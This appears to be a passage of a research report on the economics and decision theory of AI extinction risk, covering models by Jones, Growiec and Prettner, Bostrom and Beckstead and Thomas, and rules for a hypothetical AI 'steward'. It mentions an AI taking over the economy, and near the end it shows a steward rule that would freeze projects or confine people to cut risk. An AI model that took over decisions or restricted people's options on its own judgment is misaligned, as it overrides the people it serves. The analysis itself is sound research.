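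### Infinite growth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept. For the first row, Jones used a coefficient of 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic.

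| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses risk-aversion coefficients above 1.

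With a coefficient of 2, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Jumping straight to infinite consumption would therefore justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, if consumption would otherwise stay constant. But consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, which halves the advantage of the jump and gives the 7.1% in the table.

Longer lives escape the ceiling. Extra consumption makes a year slightly better when it is already nearly as good as it can be, while a lower death rate adds whole years, each worth almost the full amount. "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV," as Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides. People need more years in which to enjoy what they have. Halving the death rate, with no extra growth at all, would by itself justify a 26% risk of extinction at a coefficient of 2. (This is an original calculation in Jones's model.)

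The model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad, because each person has the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that adopting their view could lower the acceptable risk. This change would matter most for the results on longer lives, where the model weighs ordinary deaths directly against extinction.

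### How much better than death is life?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches far more cautious results with nearly the same formula. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. In the paper's model, an AI takes over the economy's main decisions. If its goals suit humanity, consumption grows by as much as 40% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. If they don't, everyone dies at once.

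In their preferred case, with a coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 1 in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2. Even if the AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner in the preferred case should go ahead as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never go ahead.

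Most of the difference from Jones comes from where utility reaches zero. Growiec and Prettner put death level with bare subsistence, the least consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. On Jones's figure of $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost 85 cents a year. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption at a coefficient of 1.5, and about 47,000 at a coefficient of 2, where Jones has six. With his value of life and everything else unchanged, their 0.28% becomes 16%. (These are original calculations, worked back from their published results.)

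Jones's choice has a problem of its own. He sets the gap for an average American, and at a coefficient of 2 the formula gives a negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh as much, or about $5,700 a year. By his own comparison, Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries. Someone at that level would have a utility of −43, so a planner who applied the formula worldwide would count their death as a gain. With logarithmic utility they would still be above zero, at about 2. (The utilities are original calculations.)

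With a coefficient of 2, the planner refuses almost any risk if the consumption level at which utility is zero is set low enough that everyone's life counts as better than death. Setting that level high enough to permit moderate risks means counting the poorest people's lives as worse than death. Logarithmic utility largely avoids this dilemma because it changes so slowly with consumption that even Growiec and Prettner's extremely low zero makes a year of life worth only 11 years of consumption.

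### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

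The best amount to spend depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if people give no weight to future generations. Giving weight to one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the figure to 29.5%.

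Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that consumption would otherwise grow by 30% a year without end.

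*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that wants to cap the monthly danger from AI without delaying AI development too long. Whether it can do both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In one scenario, an AI company puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

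Gan deliberately doesn't say whether the remaining 8% risk is worth accepting. If the catastrophe were extinction and the only alternative were to do without the technology, the 10% growth in Jones's model would justify the risk with logarithmic utility but not with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's 2003 case for safety over speed depended on counting future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only people who already exist. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) went well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching it would then raise life expectancy unless the risk of it killing everyone was above 97%.

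Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient might still wait for a better surgeon. In the version of the model that includes waiting, safety research lowers the risk each year while people keep dying of other causes.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best launch date is about nine years away, when the risk is down to 19%. At that point, the expected number of lives saved by another year of research about equals the number lost by waiting. (This example is original to this report.) Over most of the range Bostrom considers, the best delay is a few years at most. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress.

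These results assume that a year of life is worth the same to someone with 1,000 years ahead as to someone with ten. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by applying the formula for constant relative risk aversion to years of life, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health economics. That makes the best launch dates somewhat later. But with no discounting, a person with this coefficient would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. (The 40% figure is an original calculation that treats the lifespans as fixed.) Bostrom says few people would take such a bet at 50%, and many would surely refuse it at 40% too.

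Giving priority to the worst off makes Bostrom's planner accept more risk, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. The fair power rule makes a steward accept more risk for a similar reason.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the calculation as a case for speed, although it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". The reply was that a view that counts only people now alive might still be part of a more plausible view, and is worth working out separately. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion from the models, but he suggests developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full use. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

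### What carries over to empowerment

A plain sum of bits is logarithmic utility with options in place of consumption, so it shares Jones's first row and has no ceiling. It differs in how far life stands above death. In the standard example, dying is as bad as 30 doublings of a person's options would be good, compared with 8.7 doublings of consumption for Jones. If an AI raised everyone's options by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a steward would therefore refuse to run it at all. It would need a yearly risk below about 0.5%. (The calculations from here on are original.)

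The fair power rule corresponds to the lower rows of the table. With all three parameters at 1, its penalty is one over a person's number of options, which follows the same curve as a coefficient of 2. The table compares the highest risk that unlimited gains would justify on that curve, if the gains came at once and people's situation would otherwise stay the same.

| Source of the score | A year of life is worth | Highest acceptable risk |
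|---|---|---|
| Jones | 6 years of consumption | 1 in 7 |
| Growiec and Prettner | About 47,000 years of consumption | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Fair power rule, 30 bits each | About a billion years of options | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion ceiling depends on both the curve and a score for death that is a billion times further below today's level than the best possible future is above it.

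Economists can adjust that distance by changing ū, but empowerment has no such constant, and its floor is fixed at zero bits. One clear advantage of this floor over Jones's formula is that nobody alive can score below the dead, however few options they have. But it also means the calculation leaves out how people value their lives.

A steward could borrow the economists' method by adding a constant to each living person's score. If people would accept at most a 1% risk of death to double their options, the constant would have to be 69 bits, so that each person would be risking 99 bits to gain one. Nobody seems to have measured how much risk people would accept, and the answers would concern each person's own death rather than the end of humanity.

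The result on longer lives carries over only if the steward counts just the people now alive. With 30 bits now and 31 afterwards, such a steward would accept Bostrom's 97% risk, because it multiplies bits by years of life. It would accept a 21% risk to avoid a ten-year delay, even if waiting would make the technology perfectly safe, because more than a fifth of those people would die in the meantime. Without longer lives, avoiding the same delay justified only a 0.8% risk.

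But if the population stays at 8 billion, each person who lives longer takes the place of someone who would have been born. The total doesn't change, so longer lives don't justify any extinction risk. Jones gets a different answer because the number of births in his models doesn't fall when people live longer, so more people are alive at any time.

The planner's time horizon also matters. In Jones's model, deaths and discounting together make the planner care mainly about the next century or so. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a steward for all of humanity looks further ahead because, although each person's chance of dying shortens their own horizon, births offset ordinary deaths for society as a whole, while nothing offsets extinction.

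A planner who gives more weight to the future accepts more extinction risk if utility has no ceiling, but less if it has one. When Growiec and Prettner lower the discount rate from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk rises from 45% to 88% with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling. It falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with a coefficient of 1.5, which gives utility a ceiling. The results differ because the utility advantage of faster growth keeps increasing when there is no ceiling, whereas with a ceiling, slower growth eventually brings people to almost the same utility.

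The formula sets no limit on bits, but there may be one in practice. Suppose that everyone's options would grow by 2% a year without a project and by 10% with it, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the growth never stopped, a steward adding up bits would accept an 80% risk of extinction for the project. If it stopped at 60 bits per person, the project would only bring people to that limit about 830 years sooner, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 1 in 4,800. The lower risk is probably the better guide, because a million years of 10% growth is hardly believable.

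## Can any aggregation rule avoid both paralysis and recklessness?

A limit on how many bits people can ever have also limits how much danger a large gain can justify. The same holds for any rule whose score has a maximum, and the break-even formula gives the exact limit on the danger.

The break-even risk is (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − Vₓ), the gain from success divided by the difference between success and extinction. A better project raises V₁, which adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of the fraction and so moves it closer to 1. The fraction is largest when success would bring the highest value the rule can give, Vmax. That is the risk ceiling:

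$$p_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{V_{\max} - V_0}{V_{\max} - V_x}$$

The highest extinction risk the steward should ever accept is the fraction of the distance from extinction to the best possible world that humanity has yet to cover. If today's world is halfway there, this ceiling on risk is 50%. If a future after survival will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one, as MacAskill guesses, the ceiling is 90%. Anyone who wants a ceiling of 1% has to believe that humanity has already covered 99% of the distance.

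If the score has no highest value, the ceiling on acceptable extinction risk is 100%, because for any risk short of certainty, some gain is large enough to justify it. If extinction scores minus infinity, the ceiling is zero, because any chance of extinction outweighs every finite gain. The ceiling is also zero if survival has absolute priority, so that the steward considers other gains only when choosing between equally safe options.

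These original calculations apply the formula to the standard example, with a constant population, a permanent gain and no danger from refusing:

| What the steward maximizes | Break-even risk | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's options, added up | 50% | 100% |
| Each person's bits, added up | 3.2% | 100% |
| The same, with a physical limit of 60 bits per person | 3.2% | 50% |
| The fair power rule, all three parameters at 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
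| The logarithm of total bits | 0 | 0 |
| Survival first, then total bits | 0 | 0 |

Under the fair power rule, humanity has already covered all but a billionth of the distance.

A steward who uses the logarithm of total bits would value every doubling of the total equally but refuse any project with any risk of extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the disaster instead left just one survivor with a single bit, the break-even risk would jump from zero to about 1 in 800 and the ceiling from zero to 100%.

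This steward also could not compare dangers. Every option with some risk of extinction has an expected score of minus infinity, so a risk of one in a billion ties with a risk of 99%. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) lists such ties among the standard problems of multiplying infinite values by probabilities. A steward that puts survival first avoids the tie because it compares the probabilities of extinction directly.

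### Repeated bets

Rules without a ceiling have the opposite fault, recklessness. Suppose a steward that counts options is offered a bet with a 50% chance of tripling everyone's options and a 50% chance of killing everybody. The expected number of options rises by half, so the steward accepts, and it accepts again each time the bet is repeated. The chance that humanity survives ten such bets is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

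The steward has made no mistake by its own standard. If people survive, they have 59,049 times as many options as at the start, so the expected number of options is almost 58 times what it was. The steward would have accepted all ten bets as a single package, and it would accept an eleventh.

Maximizing expected value usually works well over many decisions because good and bad luck even out. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that, for a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximize it every time. But luck can even out only if the losses leave something to continue with. Imagine that humanity lived in a million isolated settlements, each taking its own separate bet. After ten rounds about 977 settlements would be left, and they would almost certainly have about 58 times as many options as the original million. When everyone shares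 one bet, the expected total is the same but the likely total is zero. (Even the settlements are a poor advertisement for counting options, since 99.9% of them die out.)

A steward that adds up bits would refuse the tripling bet, because it would triple everyone's options only if the risk of extinction were below 5%. But it can still accept a large total risk through a series of small ones. If each doubling of everyone's options carries a 1% risk of extinction, the steward keeps accepting projects until people have gone from 30 bits each to 99. That takes 69 projects, with a total risk of 50%. At 0.1% per project, it accepts 969 projects, and the total risk is 62%. As the risk per project shrinks, the total approaches 63%. If physical limits cap each person at 60 bits, only 30 doublings are possible, and the total risk is 26% at 1% per project and 3% at 0.1%.

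A ceiling below 100% limits the total risk of any series of bets, as well as the risk of a single one. Each bet the steward accepts leaves the expected score at least as high as before. If all the bets together have an extinction probability of P, the expected score can be at most (1 − P)Vmax + PVₓ, and this is at least V₀ only when P is no higher than the ceiling. So a steward with the 60-bit limit could never gamble its way past a total risk of 50%, provided that it estimated every risk correctly. (The calculations on repeated bets are original.)

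### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that no aggregation rule can avoid both paralysis and recklessness without giving up something else.

In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. Refusing any single exchange seems far too cautious, but accepting them all means almost certain death that night.

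Beckstead and Thomas define the two faults precisely:

- A theory is timid if, for some payoff and some two probabilities as close together as you like, no larger payoff at the lower probability is better than the original payoff at the higher one.
- A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some larger payoff at that probability is better than the sure one.

The proof starts with a sure payoff. If the theory is not timid, some larger payoff with a slightly lower probability is better, and a still larger payoff with a slightly lower probability again is better than that. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability down to any positive level. The probabilities can't level off above some positive limit, because one step can land exactly on that limit and the next can go below it. If "better than" is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever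 A is better than B and B is better than C, the last prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must give up transitivity. A steward that followed such a theory could prefer each new ticket to the one before and still prefer the original ticket to the last, so it could keep exchanging tickets in a circle forever.

For a steward, the sure payoff is humanity's present total, and a failed ticket is extinction. Suppose that each deal multiplies total human empowerment by ten, through more options or more people, and adds a 0.1% chance that everybody dies. A steward that adds up bits accepts every deal. After about 700 deals humanity has an even chance of being alive, and after about 6,900 it has one chance in a thousand. A steward with the fair power rule refuses the first deal, and would refuse it even if the prize were unlimited.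 (These figures are original.)

Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper bound, and timid otherwise. A rule with a ceiling of 100% is reckless, and a rule with any lower ceiling is timid, even if the ceiling is 90%, which few people would call timid in ordinary speech.

Recklessness, which many philosophers call "fanaticism", can cause paralysis as well as gambling. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization could support 10⁵² lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. A steward that counted those lives would give up almost anything people have today for such a reduction, and would accept almost any risk for an even larger future.

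### What a timid rule costs

A bounded rule can look quite reasonable. Take one that measures total bits, T, in multiples of today's 240 billion and gives the world a score of 1 − 2⁻ᵀ. Extinction scores 0, today's world scores one half, and no world can score more than 1. The ceiling is therefore 50%, and the break-even risk for the standard project is 2.2%, a little below the plain sum's. (This saturating rule and the calculations from it are original.)

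Beckstead and Thomas object that under timid rules, what we should do here can depend on distant events that we cannot affect. Suppose the steward can fund one of two settlement projects. The large one would add ten times today's total if a new technology works, and there is a 10% chance that it will. The small one would add as much as today's total, but only in different circumstances, which have a 1% chance of occurring. The saturating rule values the large project about 20 times as highly. Now suppose that a remote settlement beyond our influence will have 40 billion people with 30 bits each if the same technology works, and nobody otherwise. The rule now favors the small project, because the large one would succeed only when the total is already high and extra bits hardly raise the score.

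It is hard to see why the remote settlement should matter. In *Summary*, Francis gives a version in which the right choice depends on whether a stranger in another galaxy has decided to attempt a rescue.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind the objection, Separability, can't be true in general if only the number of lives matters. Separability says that things our choice can't affect make no difference to which option is better. Russell describes a gamble W, which creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The gambles X and Y have the same probabilities, but each outcome creates one life fewer, so W is clearly better than either. By Separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must then be better than X here and Y there. But Russell ties X and Y together with an extra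 coin toss so that, however the coins land, they create exactly as many lives between them as the two copies of W.

So unbounded rules can also depend on distant events, at least when payoffs have no limit. Russell accepts that a weaker principle, covering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, might hold and still support the objection to timidity. But he finds it hard to say what would justify the weaker principle without also justifying the stronger one, which fails.

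Russell also describes a bounded rule that does satisfy Separability. It caps nearby value and distant value separately and then adds the two capped values, so gains in one place can't always make up for losses in another. The fair power rule works much the same way when η and ρ are 1, because the steward minimizes the expected sum of people's penalties. The penalties of people it can't affect are the same whatever it does, so they cancel out when it compares its options. The rule is immune to distant events because it limits trade-offs between people, a limit Heitzig and Potham wanted for a different reason.

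Timid rules have other problems that are harder to avoid. Suppose one lottery gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is surely better. We can make a thousand changes like this, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. The final lottery gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves no one. If each change is an improvement, the final lottery is better than the first, but a timid rule can imply that it isn't, however vast the number.

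Timidity also doesn't keep a steward away from long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its happy past are forged. Under a bounded rule, helping a few people only if the records are forged can be worth more than helping everyone if they are genuine, because the world has room for improvement only in the unlikely case of forgery.

The fair power rule gives a stark example. Suppose people appear to have 30 bits each, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the records are wrong and everybody has 0 bits. The steward can double everyone's options if the records are right, or give everyone a single choice between two things if they are wrong. It should prepare for the wrong records, since that lowers the expected penalty slightly more. (This is an original calculation with all three parameters at 1.)

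### What a reckless rule costs

The standard difficulty for unbounded rules is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than each of its possible results. Someone following such a rule would always want to give back their winnings and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values, leads to a gamble like this unless it gives up the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

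They also show that reckless theories put the pursuit of infinite payoffs ahead of finite ones, however unlikely the infinite payoffs are. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff beats any sure finite payoff, then the same chance of an infinite payoff beats it too. In their example, people in the far future have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. They could build an excellent finite utopia, but a reckless planner would spend nearly all their resources looking for an infinite payoff as long as any doubt remained.

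Beckstead and Thomas show that a designer who isn't sure which rule is right can't solve the problem by having the steward maximize a weighted sum of several rules' scores, because a single unbounded rule with any weight makes the sum unbounded. Suppose the saturating rule gets 99.9% of the weight and the count of options gets 0.1%, with both scaled so that extinction scores 0 and today's world scores 1. The steward would accept a 99% risk of extinction for a project that doubled everyone's options 17 times (original calculation). If the logarithm of total bits gets any weight, the highest extinction risk the steward would accept falls to zero.

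The steward could instead use only the rule that seems most likely to be right. This prevents an extreme rule with little support from determining the decision, but the steward then ignores every objection based on the other rules.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Perhaps the steward should treat very small probabilities as zero, most simply by ignoring any outcome less likely than some threshold. But every possible future is improbable when described in enough detail, so this rule could ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas offer a fix they call tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst outcomes up to a certain total probability and uses them only to break ties.

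A steward that discounted tails below a threshold of one in a million would ignore an extinction risk of one in two million. It could then approve a million separate projects that each carried this risk, for a total risk of about 39%. (This original calculation assumes that the steward considers each project alone and that there is no other danger.) The rule is also extremely timid near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

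Tail discounting wouldn't prevent freezing either. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions usually involve a tiny change in a moderate probability rather than a tiny probability on its own. If the risk of extinction is already 50%, a slight reduction counts for as much under tail discounting as under ordinary expected value. A steward could ignore the risk only if it believed humanity was almost perfectly safe.

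The steward could go further and ignore small changes in probability as well. Tarsney proves that this leads in a circle, given only that every outcome could be a little better and that a surely better outcome is preferable to a surely worse one. The proof is easiest to follow with ten equally likely scenarios and a steward that will accept one more bit for everybody in return for any shift in probability of 10% or less. (Tarsney's argument is general, and the bits are an original illustration.)

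| | Bits per person |
|---|---|
| Start | 41 in all ten scenarios |
| After one exchange | 31 in one scenario, 42 in nine |
| After two exchanges | 32 in two scenarios, 43 in eight |
| After nine exchanges | 39 in nine scenarios, 50 in one |
| After ten exchanges | 40 in all ten scenarios |

Each exchange adds a bit everywhere and moves one scenario from the high level to the low one. The steward accepts all ten exchanges, and everybody ends up with one bit less than at the start. With a threshold of one in a million, the cycle takes a million steps, so it is less of a practical worry. But a steward that approves projects for centuries could still complete much of it.

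### Other attitudes to risk

A steward could give extra weight to bad outcomes. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, a separate function adjusts the probabilities to reflect a person's attitude to risk. If the steward squares the probability of survival, for example, its break-even risk for the standard project falls from 3.2% to 1.6% when it adds up bits, and from 50% to 29% when it counts options. The ceiling stays at 100% in both cases. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, a small adjusted probability is still above zero, so a large enough payoff can outweigh it. The option-counting steward would refuse the bet that triples everyone's options, but it would accept one that multiplied them by five, and ten of those would leave the same 0.1% chance of survival. (The figures are original.)

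Tarsney suggests letting the ranking be incomplete, so that a rational agent could have no preference between a sure gain and a small shift in the probability of something enormous. To avoid the circle, the agent would treat each choice as a commitment and refuse any exchange that conflicted with earlier ones. In the example above, it could make nine exchanges but would have to refuse the tenth. It would start with 41 bits in every scenario and end with 39 in nine out of ten. Tarsney grants that taking this freedom to the limit might be unreasonable, though not clearly irrational.

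An incomplete ranking also leaves the steward without an answer. The steward could hand such decisions to people, which may be wise, but then they need a way to make them. Tarsney also co-wrote a forthcoming paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears.

*Exceeding Expectations* takes a more ambitious approach based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone accepts that we should choose a dominant option, and Tarsney found that this seemingly weak principle settles far more choices when we are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains. Adding that uncertainty to both options can make the one with the higher expected value dominant. This happens much less readily when the higher expected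 value depends on a tiny chance of something enormous. The theory therefore requires us to take many ordinary gambles but leaves long shots optional.

This works less well for empowerment, because the bits elsewhere in the universe can't be negative and so have a minimum possible value. If the steward refuses the standard project, the total is at least that minimum plus humanity's 240 billion. If it goes ahead and everybody dies, the total can be lower. The project can therefore never dominate refusal, however small the risk, but refusal can dominate the project. If the bits elsewhere follow an exponential distribution with an average of 240 billion, the steward must refuse the standard project at any risk above about 5.1%. Below that, it may choose either option, so the rule doesn't prevent paralysis.

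The principle would give a fuller answer if the rest of the world could also make the total worse without limit, as suffering might lower a total of happiness. With uncertainty of the same size in both directions, the steward would have to accept the project at risks below 1.9% and refuse it above 5.1%. (These are original calculations, and the two-sided case uses a double exponential distribution.)

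Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because the theory only permits people to refuse a fanatical bet and doesn't count the bet as worse than the safe option.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, would rather give up formal theories in extreme cases. He treats decision theory as a model with a limited range, like a theory in physics, which a sensible person may ignore when values are enormous or probabilities tiny. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that any complete set of dispositions, formal or not, must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that one can reasonably decline to decide in advance how to answer the devil.

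That reply may be good enough for a person who will never meet the devil. It helps much less with a steward, whose designers must commit in advance. They can tell it to stop and ask whenever the stakes are extreme, but every extinction risk puts everything at stake, so it would have to ask about almost every large project.

### Does a finite world solve the problem?

The devil needs ever larger payoffs to offer, and the real world may not have them. If nobody could ever have more than 60 bits, a steward that added up bits would soon run out of deals to accept. It would accept a risk of up to 3.2% for the standard project, and never more than 50% in total. It would be neither timid nor reckless about anything that could actually happen.

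The designers wouldn't need to know exactly where the limit was. The ceiling is 25% if the limit is 40 bits, 50% if it is 60 and 90% if it is 300, but the break-even risk for the standard project is 3.2% in all three cases. The limit affects only decisions about very large gains. This is an advantage over the fair power rule, which reaches a low ceiling by making ordinary gains almost worthless too.

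Many people would still find a 50% ceiling far too high, even for a project that raised everyone from 30 bits to 60. A designer could lower the ceiling by choosing a lower limit, but would then have to claim that there is little left to gain.

A finite number of people is a weaker safeguard than a finite number of bits per person. Bostrom's figures for settling the Virgo Supercluster come to 10²³ people. If each had 30 bits, a steward that added up bits would risk everything for that future even if the chance of success were only about 8 in 100 trillion. The rule is reckless in practice even though the total is finite. To prevent this, the cap on the total has to be a modest multiple of what humanity has now.

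The saturating rule has such a limit, but it permits less risk as humanity grows. With ten times as many people at 30 bits each, its ceiling would fall from 50% to about 1 in 1,000, and the break-even risk for doubling everyone's options would fall from 2.2% to about 1 in 5,000. The designers could periodically raise the limit as the population grows. But the steward would then use a different rule for each generation, and a series of bets, each acceptable to the generation that made it, could add up to any total risk.

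Even a high ceiling doesn't prevent freezing when a project only brings a gain forward. Suppose a project would raise everybody from 30 bits to the 60-bit limit at once, and a perfectly safe version will arrive in ten years. Over a million-year future, the steward should accept a risk of no more than 1 in 200,000, although its ceiling is 50%. No improvement to the project could raise that figure, because people would already have all the bits they could ever have. (The calculations on finite worlds are original. Those for delay also assume a constant population and no other danger.)

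## Is doing nothing the safest choice?

An asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill everyone even if the steward refuses every project. Most of the break-even risks so far were calculated without this background risk, and including it changes which projects are worth a gamble.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year and never changes. The chance of extinction within 1,000 years is then about 9.5%, and humanity survives for 10,000 years on average. A project that halved the yearly risk for good would raise that average to 20,000 years. If the project also had a 50% chance of killing everyone at the outset, the average would fall back to 10,000. A steward that maximizes expected survival time should therefore accept the project if its one-off risk is below 50%.

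Discounting changes this a great deal. Giving each year 1% less weight than the year before has the same effect on the sum as an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction. If a project lowers the background risk from r₀ to r₁, and d is the yearly discount, the break-even risk is

$$p^* = \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0 + d}$$

With a 1% discount, p* falls from 50% to about 0.5%, because most of the years the project would add now count for almost nothing.

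The formula gives practically the same answer for the plain sum and for the fair power rule, as long as people have plenty of options. (The calculations in this part and the next are original. They assume a constant population with 30 bits each, and the fair power rule has all three parameters at 1 and keeps the places of the dead on the list.)

| Project and rule | Almost no discounting | 1% discounting |
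|---|---|---|
| Halves the background risk, plain sum | 50% | 0.5% |
| Halves the background risk, fair power rule | 50% | 0.5% |
| Doubles everyone's options, plain sum | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Doubles everyone's options, fair power rule | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 2.1 billion |

So the fair power rule's one-in-a-billion ceiling holds only if refusing is safe. With this background risk and a 1% discount, the ceiling is about 1%, and a steward would accept a risk of nearly that size for a project that ended the background risk. Even a steward that maximized the probability that humanity lasts another 1,000 years would accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9% to halve the yearly one. A steward that gives extinction a heavy weight would therefore still take risks, but would favour those that make humanity safer.

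The 50% figure should still worry people. Once the yearly risk is down to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives 50% again for the next halving, and taking ten such risks in a row would leave humanity with about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. The figure also applies only if the alternative is never reducing the danger. If a perfectly safe version of the project will arrive in ten years, waiting for it means ten more years at the higher yearly risk, which adds about 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. The steward should wait unless the one-off risk is lower than that.

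### What the steward would give up for safety

This change doesn't make projects that only add options easier to justify. Background risk shortens both the future in which people would enjoy the new options and the future that extinction would destroy by the same proportion, so the break-even risk stays the same. If the project also makes the world slightly more dangerous, the steward has another reason to refuse. A steward using the plain sum without discounting would refuse a permanent doubling of everyone's options if it raised the background risk by more than 1 in 300,000 a year.

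The steward would also take options away. To halve a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a steward that adds up bits without discounting would let everyone fall from 30 bits to 15, or from about a billion options to 33,000. With almost no discounting, the fair power rule would let everyone fall to a single bit, which is a choice between two options. That rule counts the first bit as much as all the others together, so halving the risk, which doubles the expected number of years, makes up for losing the other 29 bits. With a 1% discount, the fair power rule would still let each person fall to about 200 options.

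This is an odd result for a rule meant to protect people's power. Under the earlier assumptions, the worst such a steward could do was freeze. Once the calculation includes the background risk, the steward has a reason to confine people, and that reason gets stronger the more dangerous it believes the world is.

### Dangers that build up and dangers that come once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of danger. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, so it accumulates with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit an Earth without defences over a century than over a decade. A step risk comes with a single change, such as switching on a new kind of AI. It depends on whether people make the change and how well they prepare, and it does not grow just because time passes.

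The background risk in the example is a state risk, and the one-off risk of the project is a transition risk. Delay increases the state risk, and it can reduce the transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the project safer. Gan applies the distinction to AI. Slowing development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause stops the transition risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. Safety research lowers the transition risk. In Gan's scenario, if an AI company devotes all its computing power to that research, the monthly danger from a model of given ability halves after 2.9 months, a figure based on the judgments of a forecasting group.

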